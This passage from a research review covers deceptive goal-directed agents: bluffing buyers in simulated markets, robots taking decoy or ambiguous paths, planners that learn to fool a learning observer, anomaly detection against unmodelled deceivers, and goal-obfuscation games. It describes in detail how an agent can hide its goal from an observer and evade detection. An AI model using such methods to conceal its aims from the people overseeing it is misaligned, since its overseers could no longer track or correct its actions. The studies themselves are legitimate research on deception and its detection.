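Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, trace the chain of responses in a simulated purchase. A buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller, who knows how far the buyer is from each fruit but not which one the buyer prefers, watches and then sets a price for each. The buyer then buys one. The two fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

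The honest buyer is mover 0, and a seller who takes its choice at face value is observer 0. If the buyer walks 8 steps to an apple when an orange is only 2 steps away, the apple must be worth at least 8 to it, and the seller charges just under 8.

Buyer 1 exploits this inference. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and worth 0.5, while the orange is 9 steps away and worth 9.5. Leaving out the small amount of randomness in the simulated choices, the sums are as follows:

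- An honest buyer takes the orange and gains 9.5 − 9 = 0.5. The seller then charges about 9 for an orange, so the buyer gains another 0.5 at the till, or about 1 in all.
- A deceptive buyer takes the unwanted apple and loses 0.5. The seller now thinks that the apple could be worth anything from 1 to 10, and prices both fruits at about 5. The buyer gets its orange for 5 and gains 4.5, or about 4 in all.

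In the simulations, when one fruit is very close, buyer 1 takes it regardless of which fruit it prefers. Seller 1 knows this, so when the buyer picks the close fruit, she ignores the choice and sets the same price for both. If the buyer walks to the distant fruit, she takes this as strong evidence that the buyer likes it, because no buyer would walk that far to bluff.

The researchers describe buyer 2 as then being "cornered". It can manage only small ruses, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away, and otherwise behaves much like buyer 1. The chain of reasoning slows here instead of cycling. An observer can reverse a signal that is always false, and a double bluff exploits that reversal. But buyer 1 chooses the close fruit whatever its tastes, so seller 1 can only disregard the choice, which leaves buyer 2 no reversal to exploit.

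The gains from depth level off in this game, but Alon and colleagues don't claim this holds in every setting. They add that a seller who reasons too deeply for her customer distrusts honest buyers and can lose as a result. Deeper reasoning also takes a lot of computation. With n possible opponent models, an agent at depth k has to solve n^k planning problems, so five models mean 25 problems at depth 2 and 625 at depth 4.

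### Noticing a deception without understanding it

An observer that lacks the resources to reason more deeply may still notice that something is wrong. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team, proposes a method called ℵ-IPOMDP. An IPOMDP (interactive partially observable Markov decision process) is a framework for agents that plan while keeping track of other agents' beliefs. The aleph stands for opponents that the agent can't model.

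The main test is a game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing for that round. The receiver thinks senders come in three types. One makes random offers, and the other two start low and raise their offers after a refusal, each up to its own limit. The receiver gains by refusing early offers from a sender who will raise them, but should accept any offer from a random sender, because refusing doesn't improve later offers.

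A deeper sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer, which persuades the receiver that the offers are random, and then making much lower ones. The receiver never detects the deception, because a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with the same probability, so no run of low offers counts against that explanation. Bayes' rule only compares the explanations the receiver already considers, so it can't show that all of them are wrong.

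The new method adds two checks from outside that comparison:

1. The receiver simulates many games against each type of sender and compresses the resulting sequences of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. If the real sequence compresses unusually well or badly, it isn't typical of that type. A sender who keeps repeating a low offer fails here.
2. The receiver compares its total earnings so far with the range it would expect from each type.

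The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check. Once no type is left, the receiver refuses every later offer, which hurts both players. The sender knows this in advance, so the threat of refusal can deter the sender before the receiver carries it out.

Deceptive senders still posed as random ones, but they had to vary their offers and keep the receiver's earnings plausible. At one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The split was fairer, but the ratio can also fall because the sender earns less. The researchers call the outcome more equitable "if potentially less lucrative".

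When the researchers tightened the checks, the receiver overreacted, mistaking truly random senders for impostors and refusing money on offer. Against one kind of deceiver, some settings cut the receiver's earnings to less than half of what it earned with no protection. The best settings also depended on the opponent, and an observer who can't model her opponent can't know which to use.

Another experiment used a zero-sum game. A player who knew the payoffs bluffed, and an opponent who reasoned more deeply saw through the bluff and exploited it. With the new method, the bluffer noticed that the opponent was behaving oddly and switched to the choice with the best guaranteed result, which in this game was honest play. The opponent adjusted, and both ended up with zero.

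A similar check could work on the grid. The naive recognizer only compares the goals with one another, so it remains almost certain of A even when the mover has just walked past it. By then A's cost difference has risen from 0 to 2, and each further step towards (4,4) adds another 2. An observer who tracked that number would become suspicious, but she could notice nothing before the ninth of the path's 16 steps, because the path is an optimal route to A until it passes A.

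## What happens when the same trick is used again and again?

An observer who meets the same mover repeatedly can learn to distrust it without reasoning about bluffs, as long as she finds out where each journey ended and counts the decoys. Suppose that on the two-goal grid she starts out thinking that 10% of journeys are decoys, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen one decoy in ten journeys. The mover then sends a decoy every time. After n journeys, her estimate of the share of decoys is (1 + n)/(10 + n), which reaches one half when n is 8. If she still trusts the path in a tie, the ninth decoy is the last one that works. From the tenth journey on, she infers that the mover is heading for the goal its path doesn't suggest. If her initial 10% estimate carries only the weight of two journeys instead of ten, she starts doing this after two decoys.

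### Six rounds with the same robot

In the last of their seven studies, Dragan and colleagues tested how people respond to repetition. They recruited 60 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 51 who answered a control question correctly. Each person watched a dot-shaped robot travel to one of two goals in six rounds, each with a different layout. At the midpoint of each journey, the person guessed the goal, then watched the rest of the path, which revealed the answer.

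The robot followed one of three strategies, and each person saw only one of them:

- It always took a decoy path.
- It always took an ambiguous path.
- It took a decoy path in the first round and after that followed a 50/50 mix of decoys and open motion, which makes the true goal as obvious as possible. This mix is the equilibrium of the matching-pennies game.

The first decoy fooled everyone who saw it, while the first ambiguous path fooled about 40%. But by the sixth round, the ambiguous path fooled significantly more people than the decoy. Over all six rounds, a mix of the two strategies led to significantly more wrong guesses than either one alone.

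The decoy and the ambiguous path did not differ significantly over all six rounds. The researchers attributed this to the small number of people and rounds. Only about 17 people saw each strategy, so a rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

The totals still give some idea of how far people adapted. The ambiguous path fooled people about half the time overall, and the decoy slightly less often. Since the decoy fooled everyone in the first round, it fooled at most about 40% of people on average in the other five. People guessing by coin toss would have been wrong 50% of the time. So after the first round, the decoy probably helped people identify the real goal more than it misled them, although they were far from always inferring the opposite of what it suggested.

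The mix succeeded partly by luck. An even mix fools half of all observers on average, so if the first decoy fools everyone, the expected deception rate over six rounds is (1 + 5 × ½)/6, or about 58%. But everyone in this group saw the same sequence, with decoys in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and open motion in rounds 3 and 5. A person who trusted the path every time would have been wrong in four of the six rounds, but in only three if the coin had produced one fewer decoy.

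People in this group did keep trusting the robot. They made more mistakes in the decoy rounds than in the honest ones, even in round 6, when the constant decoy had already lost much of its effect on the other group. The two honest rounds seem to have kept the decoy effective. Dragan and colleagues expect trust to settle at 50% over many more rounds, at which point the mix would do no better than the ambiguous path.

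### Twenty rounds with a changing set of tricks

Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, object that six rounds with six fixed paths are much like seeing six new paths once each. They also point out that a guess between two goals is right half the time by chance. In their own three studies, people watched a simulated robot approach one of two targets and moved a slider towards the target they expected it to reach. The researchers measured the slider's average distance from the true target, leaving out the first and last 5% of the journey. Scores range from 0 (right throughout) to 1 (wrong throughout), and leaving the slider in the middle gives 0.5.

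In the first study, 35 people saw a decoy path, a switching path and an ambiguous path five times each. On the first showing, the average error was 0.75 for the decoy path, 0.66 for the switching path and 0.60 for the ambiguous path. By the fifth showing, the error had fallen significantly for all three. The drop for the ambiguous path is surprising because its long straight stretch doesn't indicate the target. People may have learned when the turn comes and moved the slider sooner.

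For the second study, the researchers gave the robot a fourth option, the direct path. Each trick also had a variant with an extra turn at the last moment. The robot chose among the four types of path at random, and each time it used one, half of that type's probability moved to types it had used less often. Another 30 people watched 20 rounds. Their average error was 0.57 in the first round, then stayed between 0.47 and 0.54, never again significantly different from the chance level of 0.5. The robot therefore kept its target hidden for all 20 rounds, but it misled people on average only in the first.

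The direct path contributed as much to this as the tricks did. It produced an average error of only 0.1 in practice rounds, before people had seen any deception, but 0.5 when it was mixed in with the tricks. Ayub and colleagues had predicted that the tricks would stay more deceptive than the direct path, but by the later rounds the four types hardly differed. They concluded that the way the robot chooses among its paths matters more than the paths themselves.

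In the third study, another 30 people watched a robot that chose among the four types with equal probability in every round. For the first four rounds, people did about equally badly against this robot and the adaptive one. In every round from the fifth on, their error was significantly higher against the adaptive robot.

Game theory would suggest the opposite, because the adaptive rule is easier to predict. Suppose the robot starts with all four types at 25% and then uses a decoy. The decoy's probability falls to 12.5%, and each of the others rises to about 29%. If the robot next heads straight for one target, it is either on a direct path or on another decoy. Leaving out the last-moment variants, the odds are 29 to 12.5 in favor of a direct path, so an observer who knows the rule can trust the path and be right 70% of the time. If the robot instead chose at random with equal probabilities,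 she would be right only half the time.

Ayub and colleagues attribute their result to repetition. They argue that an equal random choice often uses the same trick twice in a row, and people don't fall for it the second time. If so, the adaptive rule works because observers expect to see the last trick again. An observer who expected a change each time would find the adaptive rule easier to predict than the random choice. The studies included no observers who knew the rule, and 20 rounds may be too few for people to work it out.

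The researchers also defend the rule with an entropy calculation. In simulated runs of 20 rounds, the adaptive rule scored 1.98 bits and the equal random choice 1.79, out of a maximum of 2. But this figure measures how evenly the robot used the four types during a run, not how hard the next one is to guess. A robot that went through the four types in a fixed order would score the full 2 bits, and Ayub and colleagues note that people would soon spot such a pattern.

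Repetition also changes what people think of the robot. After 20 rounds with the adaptive rule, everyone said its movements were intentional, and trust ratings averaged 2.2 out of 7. In an earlier study by Dragan and colleagues, five of 12 people thought a single deceptive reach was an accident.

People adapt in similar ways to influence that involves no deception. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), a simulated robot car tried to make human drivers slow down. It succeeded at first, but over repeated encounters, online participants learned to ignore it, and 12 in-person participants learned to anticipate and avoid it. In basketball, a player may look one way and pass the other, which slows opponents' responses and causes more errors. Güldenpenning, Böer and colleagues report in *Context-specific adaptation for head fakes in basketball*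 (2024) that the size of this effect depends on how often such fakes occur.

Studies of deceptive robots still often test only one deceptive encounter. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), which borrows the teasing tricks of ice cream vendors, each participant experienced one handover with tricks and one without. The researchers say repeated exposure might make the tricks less novel or damage trust more.

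### Why a mover that reacts falls behind

A mover whose trick has stopped working can switch to another. The mover's success then depends on whether it responds to what the observer did last time or works out what she will do next.

The observer from the start of this section counts decoys and distrusts the path once her estimate rises above one half. After nine decoys in a row have fooled her, her estimate is 10/19, so she now distrusts the path.

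One mover chooses whatever would have fooled the observer on the previous journey. She trusted the ninth path, so the mover uses a decoy for the tenth time, but by now she distrusts it and gets the goal right. The mover then switches to walking openly. This fools her twice, while her estimate sinks back to one half and she starts to trust again. The mover is still responding to her earlier distrust, so it walks openly a third time, and she gets the goal right. It then returns to decoys, which also fool her twice and fail the third time. From the tenth journey on, she gets this mover's goal right every third time.

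A second mover keeps the same count she does. It walks openly on the tenth journey because it knows she will distrust it. This lowers her estimate to 10/20, so she will trust the next path, and the mover sends a decoy. By alternating like this, it fools her on every journey.

Such perfect alternation would be obvious to anyone who looked at the order of the tricks as well as their number. The table compares four movers from the tenth journey on, first against the observer who only counts and then against one who has worked out the mover's rule:

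| Mover | Fools the counting observer | Fools an observer who knows the mover's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always sends a decoy | 0% | 0% |
| Responds to her last reading | 67% | 0% |
| Works out her next reading | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

### Four hundred journeys against a neural network

Cao and colleagues study this problem with an observer that learns. A reacting mover tunes its behaviour to the observer it met on the last journey, but by the next journey the observer has learned from that one. They call this handicap *adaptation lag*.

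Their observer is a small neural network that takes in the mover's positions and gives a probability for each of five goals. The researchers first train it on the paths of an honest planner that always takes the shortest route, so it begins as a naive observer. Each journey then has four steps:

1. The mover crosses a grid of 49 by 49 or 100 by 100 squares with large obstacles.
2. The observer sees the first 40 to 60% of the path and gives its probabilities.
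3. The mover receives those probabilities.
4. The observer receives the whole path and the true goal, and makes one small training update.

Each run lasts 400 journeys, and the researchers repeated each experiment 100 times. They compared their own method with an honest mover, the ambiguity method of Liu and colleagues, a later method called DEAM, and a reactive mover. The reactive mover gets a higher reward when the observer assigns a lower probability to the true goal, and it adjusts its behaviour after every journey.

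The ambiguity method deceived the observer fairly well at first, when its network had seen only efficient paths. Over successive journeys, the observer assigned a steadily higher probability to the true goal for all four comparison methods. By the last journey, it identified the goal early in the path. Cao and colleagues explain that these movers' routes stay fixed or vary only slightly, so the observer learns which opening stretch leads to which goal. The reactive mover changed its routes, but they stayed close together.

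An ambiguous path fails here, though one held up well over six rounds with people, probably because "ambiguous" covers two different properties. On the route that Dragan and colleagues used, the robot took the same straight course whichever of the two goals it had, so observers could learn nothing about its goal until it turned. The ambiguity method instead looks for a path that is hard for a cost-based recognizer to interpret, and on a map with obstacles and five goals, it can produce a different such path for each goal. An observer that has seen the path before then recognizes it at once, even though a naive recognizer may give several goals similar probabilities.

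The observer may also have simply learned which goal was common. The paper gives two accounts of how the experiment sets the goal. In one, the mover gets a new random goal at the start of every journey. In the other, the researchers draw one of five combinations of start and goal at the beginning of the experiment. If the goal stayed the same for all 400 journeys, the observer could have learned to name it without reading the path, and no route could have hidden it from an observer who had worked this out. That would explain part of the rise in the true goal's probability.

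A second test added pirates, who head for whichever goal the observer thinks most likely and try to intercept the mover. The scenario comes from earlier work by Nichols and others. *Leveraging Adversarial Machine Learning Techniques for Deceptive Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Nichols, 2022) describes a planner that cut a neural network's accuracy to 10%, compared with 46% on near-optimal paths, while adding no more than 16% to path length. Nichols deliberately kept the network naive, training it only on near-optimal paths and never updating it, and left observers who expect deception to future work.

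Cao and colleagues put movers and observers into the pirate scenario after 50, 200 and 400 journeys of learning, with 100 trials for each combination. The pirates caught every kind of mover more often as the observer gained experience. The mover that used the researchers' own method had the lowest capture rate at every stage, and its rate rose the most slowly.

### Anticipating how the observer learns

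The researchers' method, Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP), adjusts the mover on two schedules. After every journey, it changes the mover's behaviour in response to the observer's latest probabilities. After every second journey, it also revises the starting point for those changes, so that the mover will do well once the observer has updated again.

Over the 400 journeys, DeMP kept the probability of the true goal lower than any other method did, but its paths were slightly longer. Its routes also became more varied, while the reactive mover's stayed clustered. When the researchers made the slower adjustment after every journey instead of every second one, DeMP lost its advantage and performed about as badly as the reactive mover. It also performed slightly worse when the intervals between adjustments were very long.

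The researchers say that DeMP anticipates the observer's learning. If so, it resembles the mover in the table that works out the observer's next reading. It no longer needs the observer to stay the same, but it still depends on the observer learning in a fixed way. The experiments use one observer design, which always makes one small update from the most recent journey. Because the network's input is only the current path, it cannot directly use the order of earlier tricks. An observer that learned faster, retrained on all past journeys or knew how DeMP works might do much better.

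It is also unclear whether anticipation explains the result. The researchers' proof relies on a term that describes how the mover's path will change the observer's next update. To calculate that term, the mover would need to know the observer's learning rule and internal settings, but it sees only the observer's probabilities. The main text's formula for the slower adjustment has no such term, and the researchers also drop the second-order terms to save computing time. Some anticipation may survive, because the slower adjustment uses feedback from an observer that has already updated once or twice. But the result could equally arise because adjusting at two speeds makes the mover's routes varied enough to confuse this observer.

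Testing a mover that picks its route at random, with fixed probabilities, from a deliberately varied set would help to separate these explanations. None of the movers compared with DeMP works this way. Such a mover would need no feedback and would have no lag. If it did as well as DeMP, variety would explain the result. If DeMP did clearly better, it would have to be exploiting weaknesses in how the network learns.

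With five equally likely goals, the prior probability of the true goal is 20%, and only an observer with a wrong model of the mover can average less than that. DeMP aims both to conceal the goal and to mislead the observer. Its reward grows as the true goal's probability falls towards zero, but another part of its objective pulls all five probabilities towards 20%. The true goal's probability is lower under DeMP than under the other methods, but without the actual value we can't tell whether DeMP conceals the goal or misleads the observer, and only concealment could last against an observer who learned the mover's strategy.

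### What each side is told

The observer in this setup gets a great deal of help because it learns the true goal after every journey, as people did in the studies by Dragan and colleagues. A guard who sees a convoy arrive would also know its goal, but one who loses sight of it halfway might never find out whether her guess was right. She could not then count decoys or label past paths, so a fixed trick could keep working for much longer than it does in these experiments. She might even become more confident in a wrong model if she treated her own guesses as the answers.

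The mover also gets help, because it sees the probability that the observer gave to each of the five goals. Someone planning routes for cash trucks would be unlikely to get these probabilities from robbers. At best, the planner might notice where the robbers had waited, which would reveal their first choice but not how sure they were or how likely they thought the other four goals were. Both the reactive mover and DeMP need all the probabilities to calculate their rewards. With less feedback, they would have to estimate the missing probabilities, and poor estimates would add to the lag.

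## What can a mover still hide from a strategic observer?

A mover can't, on average, mislead an observer who has the right model of its strategy, but it can still keep her unsure. How much this helps the mover depends on what she has to do before the journey ends. Several studies therefore make the observer act along the way and measure how much worse she does because she is unsure.

### Bananas at two goals

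*The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023) puts a pile of bananas at each of two goals on an open grid. The mover wants to find as many bananas as possible at its true goal. After each of its steps, the observer eats one banana from either pile, or half a banana from each. She doesn't know which goal is the true one, so she considers how many bananas she will have eaten there in either case and tries to make the smaller number as large as possible. This guards against the worst case without assigning a probability to either goal.

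Each step changes the mover's distance to each goal by 1. An *ambiguous move* changes both distances in the same direction, and an *explicit move* brings the mover closer to one goal and farther from the other. On the two-goal grid from earlier, with the start at (4,0), A at (0,4) and B at (8,4), a step up is ambiguous and a step left or right is explicit. A mover heading for B needs four moves of each kind.

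In the equilibrium that the researchers found, the mover takes a shortest path and makes all its ambiguous moves first. The observer follows two rules:

- After an explicit move, she eats from the goal that the mover has just approached.
- After an ambiguous move, she adds the bananas already eaten at each goal to the mover's remaining distance from it. She eats from the goal with the lower total, because that is where she stands to do worse. If the totals are equal, she eats half a banana from each.

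Here is what these rules cost a mover bound for B:

| Path to B | Steps | Eaten at A | Eaten at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up four, right four | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Right four, up four | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Left one, up four, right five | 10 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Left four, up four, right eight | 16 | 8 | 8 |

If the observer had known the goal, she would have eaten eight bananas at B. The ambiguous path saves two of them, but the full decoy path saves none, even though she eats from the wrong pile for the first eight of its 16 steps.

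The observer takes every explicit move at face value, including the false ones. The decoy still fails because the mover has to undo each step it takes away from B, and she eats a banana at B while it does so. On this grid, the mover saves half a banana during the climb for each step of the feint and loses a whole one on the way back. The paper proves that a feint can at best break even against this observer. In its worked example, the mover lost four bananas on a shortest path with the ambiguous moves first, five on a shortest path with the explicit moves first, and six with a feint.

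The order of the moves matters because an explicit move helps the observer only after it happens. A mover that starts on the row between the two goals can't hide anything because it has no ambiguous moves to make on its way.

Guarding against the worst case can also leave the observer with fewer bananas. In one test, the observer instead always split her banana after an ambiguous move. Starting from one corner of the grid, she ate 7 bananas, compared with 6 when guarding against the worst case, if the first goal was the true one, but 1.5 compared with 3 if the second was. Always splitting would gain her bananas on average if she thought the first goal was more than 60% likely, but the observer in this game has no such estimate.

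### An observer with a prior

The 2025 Bayesian game by Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues still has two goals, but it also allows obstacles and roads of different lengths. For each unit of time the mover travels, the observer commits one unit of defensive resources to one goal or the other, and she can't move it later. She tries to maximize the expected amount at the true goal, while the mover tries to minimize it.

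The observer's equilibrium strategy depends on only one number, the closest the mover has come to the goal with the higher prior. She allocates to that goal if a step brings the mover closer to it than ever before, and to the other goal otherwise. When roads differ in length, the probability that she allocates to the higher-prior goal is the new progress divided by the length of the road. For example, if a road of length 3 brings the mover 1 unit closer, the probability is one third.

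Suppose goal A has a prior of 60% and goal B 40%. A mover heading for A starts 8 steps away, so it must make 8 steps of new progress whatever route it takes. It always faces 8 units of defence, as many as if the observer had known its goal from the start.

A mover bound for B can do better by going up column 4 first. Each of those four steps also brings it closer to A, so the observer spends four units on A, then four on B as the mover turns right. Averaged over both goals, she spends 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 units on the mover's true goal, compared with 8 if the goal were not secret.

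A decoy path through A would lose this saving. The observer would put nothing at B while the mover approached A, but would then put one unit there at each of the mover's eight remaining steps.

### Holding the belief at one half

On the open grid, movers bound for either goal go up column 4, so the observer's belief stays at the prior until their paths diverge. On a map with obstacles or unequal roads, the best path to B may include a middle stretch where the observer's rule has her switch her allocation between the goals or choose one at random. She has no reason to follow such a rule unless she thinks the goals are equally likely, because if A were even slightly more probable, she would do better to allocate everything to A.

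The mover therefore has to bring her belief in A down from 60% to 50% before the middle stretch begins. It does this by mixing two paths:

1. A mover bound for B always takes the same path, the one that does best against the observer's rule.
2. A mover bound for A starts out along that path too. At the beginning of the middle stretch, it leaves with probability 1/3 and goes straight to A. With probability 2/3 it stays on the path to B, and turns towards A only at the end of the stretch.

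If the observer sees the mover stay on the path, the weight for A is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 and the weight for B is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. She now assigns each goal a probability of 50% and continues to do so until the end of the stretch. In general, a mover with the likelier goal stays with probability equal to the lower prior divided by the higher one.

This doesn't break the rule that her average belief in the true goal can't fall below its prior. A third of the movers bound for A leave early, which raises her belief in A to 100%. Her belief is 50% for the other two thirds, so the average over all movers bound for A is 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 50% = 67%.

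A mover bound for A faces the same total whether or not it takes the longer path, so it has no reason of its own to prefer these odds. Its detour helps hide movers bound for B, so the odds matter most to someone who plans journeys to both goals, such as a company that sends out cash trucks.

In the researchers' main example, on a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles and the same 60/40 prior, the likelier goal was 15 steps away. A mover heading there faced 15 units of defence. The average over both goals, weighted by the prior, was 11.4, so a mover heading for the other goal faced only 6. On some maps, the mover has no such advantage. In another of their examples, the best plan was to go directly to the true goal, and the observer's uncertainty did not help the mover.

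### Planners built for a naive observer

The researchers then tested paths designed for a naive observer against the equilibrium observer. They used the objectives of Dragan and colleagues to generate a decoy path and an ambiguous path for each goal. For each obstacle density, from 0 to 40% of the squares, they used 200 random 20-by-20 grids. The start, the goals and the 60/40 prior stayed the same throughout.

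Ambiguous and decoy paths both did worse than equilibrium play, though the ambiguous paths did better than the decoys. The whole difference comes from trips to the less likely goal, because a mover heading to the more likely goal can't reduce its losses against this observer.

The two-goal grid suggests why ambiguity works better against a strategic observer. A path that keeps the naive recognizer undecided often brings the mover closer to both goals, and that observer can't tell from those steps which goal is the true one either. But the ambiguous path can differ from the equilibrium path. On a map with obstacles, the ambiguous planner may take a detour to keep the two goals' calculated probabilities close together, while the equilibrium path makes a detour only if it lowers the defence at the true goal.

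As obstacles became denser, the mover saved less on average, but the amount varied more from map to map. Walls helped the mover when they kept the routes to the two goals together for longer, and helped the observer when they separated the routes early.

### When the naive recognizer is good enough

However, when the researchers replaced the equilibrium observer with one who allocates to whichever goal the naive recognizer ranks higher, the new observer did exactly as well on maps without obstacles.

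On the two-goal grid, the naive observer makes the same choices as the equilibrium observer. While the mover climbs column 4, the recognizer's probability for A stays at the prior of 60%, so the naive observer allocates to A. After the mover's first step right, the probability of B rises to 83%, and she switches to B. Even on the 10-by-10 grid with obstacles, the naive observer placed an average of 11 units at the true goal, only 3.5% less than the equilibrium figure of 11.4.

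But the mover in these comparisons played its equilibrium strategy, which protects it against a strategic observer but isn't designed to exploit a naive one. A mover that knows the recognizer can do much better, even without obstacles. With the 60/40 prior, the recognizer favours A in columns 0 to 4 and B from column 5 onwards. A mover bound for A can take one step right, go up column 5, then take five steps left. The naive observer puts the first five units on B and only the last five on A, whereas the equilibrium observer would have put eight on A.

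If movers bound for B still go up column 4, the naive observer's average falls from 6.4 units to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 units. Her recognizer is therefore good enough against an opponent who assumes she is strategic, but it puts her at a disadvantage once the opponent finds out she isn't.

### One guess among 200 places

With only two goals, the observer has a good chance of being right whatever the mover does. In *Delay-Predictability Tradeoffs in Reaching a Secret Goal* (Tsitsiklis and Xu, 2017), any place on the map can be the goal. The observer knows the map, the mover's entire strategy and every step so far. She lacks only the goal and the results of the mover's private coin tosses. She can guess once, at any time, and wins if she names the goal correctly by the time the mover arrives. Tsitsiklis and Xu compare her to police who can raid one location before the suspects change their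 methods.

The mover can walk past any number of other candidates on its way, so a longer journey offers more cover. Let w be the average number of steps that the mover is willing to take, and d the map's diameter, which is the shortest distance between the two places farthest apart. If all places are equally likely to be the goal, the lowest risk of a correct guess that the mover can guarantee itself lies within these limits:

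1/(2w + 1) ≤ risk ≤ 2/(w − d)

The result applies when w is larger than d and no larger than the number of places. With 200 places, a diameter of 10 and an average journey of 50 steps, the risk is between 1/101, or about 1%, and 2/40, or 5%. A blind guess would be right 0.5% of the time, so watching at least roughly doubles the observer's chances. If the mover takes 100 steps on average, the limits fall to about 0.5% and 2.2%.

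To prove the lower limit, Tsitsiklis and Xu give the observer a simple method. She knows the mover's strategy, so she can work out when the mover is most likely to arrive. She waits until then and guesses the mover's current location. If every possible arrival time had a probability below 1%, the arrivals would be spread over more than 100 times, and the average arrival time would be more than 50. So if the average is 50, some arrival time must have a probability of about 1% or more.

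This observer learns nothing from the mover's direction. She would do just as well if the path gave no clue to the goal, because the mover still has to be at its goal at some point.

The observer has some chance of finding the goal even if she doesn't know the mover's strategy. Suppose she picks one of the first 100 steps at random and guesses that the goal is wherever the mover is at that step. A mover that averages 50 steps arrives within 100 at least half the time, and she picks the exact step of arrival one time in 100. She is therefore right at least 0.5% of the time, which is no better than a blind guess in this example but would be on a larger map. No path within the mover's budget can reduce her chance below this, because her guess doesn't rely on a model of the mover.

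For the upper limit, the researchers construct a strategy for the mover:

1. The mover picks a network of 199 links that connects all 200 places without forming any closed circuit. It plans a round trip that crosses each link once in each direction, which takes 398 steps.
2. It cuts the round trip into overlapping segments of 40 consecutive places, one beginning at each step. There are 398 segments, and every place lies on at least 40 of them.
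3. It picks at random one of the segments that contain its goal, walks to the start of that segment in at most 10 steps, and follows it until it reaches the goal.

The mover could announce its segment in advance, and the observer would still have less than a 5% chance of guessing its goal. The probability that a particular place is the goal and that the mover picks a particular segment is at most 1/200 × 1/40, or 1/8000. For each segment, the observer's best guess is right for only one place, so over all 398 segments she is right with a probability of at most 398/8000.

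With a segment of 40 places, the risk stays above 1/40 because the round trip visits some places more than once. If the map has a circuit that visits every place exactly once, the same method brings the risk down to 1/40, or 2.5%. On a map where every place connects directly to every other, the mover can get close to the lower limit by picking 99 other places at random and visiting them and the goal in random order. It then reaches the goal in about 50 steps on average, and the observer has a 1% chance of guessing the goal correctly.

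In simulations on random networks of 100 places, the risk fell almost exactly in proportion to the increase in average journey length, as the theory predicts.

The result is less informative when some goals are much more likely than others. If one of the 200 places has a prior of 10%, the observer can guess it every time and be right 10% of the time, so the lower limit is 10%. The general formula then gives an upper limit of 100%, which is uninformative. A convoy with five known destinations is an extreme case, because nearly every place on the map has a prior of zero.

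The observer's simple method also wins by guessing when the mover arrives. That would suit police who want to find evidence, but an observer who needs time to prepare a defence would have to guess earlier, and the mover may be able to hide its goal better from her.

### When the observer can rerun the planner

Research on goal obfuscation looks for plans that fit several goals at once. It also considers an observer who reruns the mover's planner with each candidate goal. *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of how agents' behaviour can reveal or conceal their intentions, calls a planner *secure* if it produces the same observations whichever goal it is given.

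*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) defines a *k-ambiguous plan* as one whose observations are consistent with the true goal and k − 1 decoy goals. Such a plan can still reveal the true goal when the observer reruns the planner, so the version in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* picks its goal at random.

That protection depends on sensors missing part of what the mover does. If the observer sees every step, paths to different goals must separate eventually. In *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020) study how late this can happen. They plan paths to all the goals together and assume that the observer has the complete list of paths. They measure how far the mover still has to go when only one goal fits its path. The mover can limit this distance and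 find the most efficient set of paths, or set a budget for the paths and minimize the distance.

On the two-goal grid, if both goals are to have equal protection, movers can at best hide their destination until they are 3 steps from it. Movers bound for A and B can share column 4 as far as (4,4), but the next step reveals which goal they are heading for. Taking a longer path doesn't help. If the paths shared a few more steps towards B, movers bound for B could hide their goal for longer, but those bound for A would reveal theirs farther from A.

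The limit for the whole map depends only on its closest pair of goals. Suppose there is a third goal, C, at (8,6), two steps above B. Movers bound for B and C can both go to (8,5), between the two, and reveal their goal only with the final step. A is far from both, but movers bound for A can also hide their goal until the final step if some movers bound for B and C first walk right up to A and then turn away. A mover standing next to A could then still be going to any of the three.

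This guarantee only prevents the observer from being certain. If all three goals are equally likely and half the movers bound for B and C make the detour past A, an observer who sees a mover beside A gives A a probability of 50%. If only one in ten makes the detour, she gives it 83%. Most observers would act on 83%, so the mover may need to make the detour much more often than the guarantee requires.

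Gaps in the observer's view also help the mover hide its goal. On one of the researchers' example maps, which had four destinations, the shortest paths revealed the goal up to 3 steps before arrival when the observer could see every junction, but at most 1 step before when some junctions were hidden from her.

### Choosing when to commit

The 2025 Bayesian game lets the observer spread her resources over the whole journey. In practice she may have to send them all to one place, with no chance to change her mind. Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2025), in *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications*, study an observer who can decide only once. Her defence fails if she picks the wrong target, and if she picks the right one, her chance of success depends on how far away the attacker still is.

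Suppose that on the two-goal grid, with even priors, an observer who picks the correct goal has a one-eighth chance of defending it for each step the mover still has to take. If the mover goes up column 4, she can't be sure of the goal until it has 3 steps left, when her chance is 37.5%. She would do better to guess before it sets out, because she would guess correctly half the time and then be certain to succeed. If the mover goes right first, she could wait one step and succeed 87.5% of the time.

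An ambiguous path can make watching the mover useless without misleading the observer. The equilibrium strategies come from having each side respond repeatedly to the average of the other's past play. In experiments, these strategies protected the targets better than less flexible rules about when to decide.

### More goals, and secrets on both sides

*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bayesian approach to more than two goals, in a game with the roles swapped, where the defender knows which asset is real and places resources at decoys to mislead an approaching attacker. The paper formulates the game as a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently. But the program grows exponentially with the length of the game, and the experiment uses only two assets on a 4-by-4 grid.

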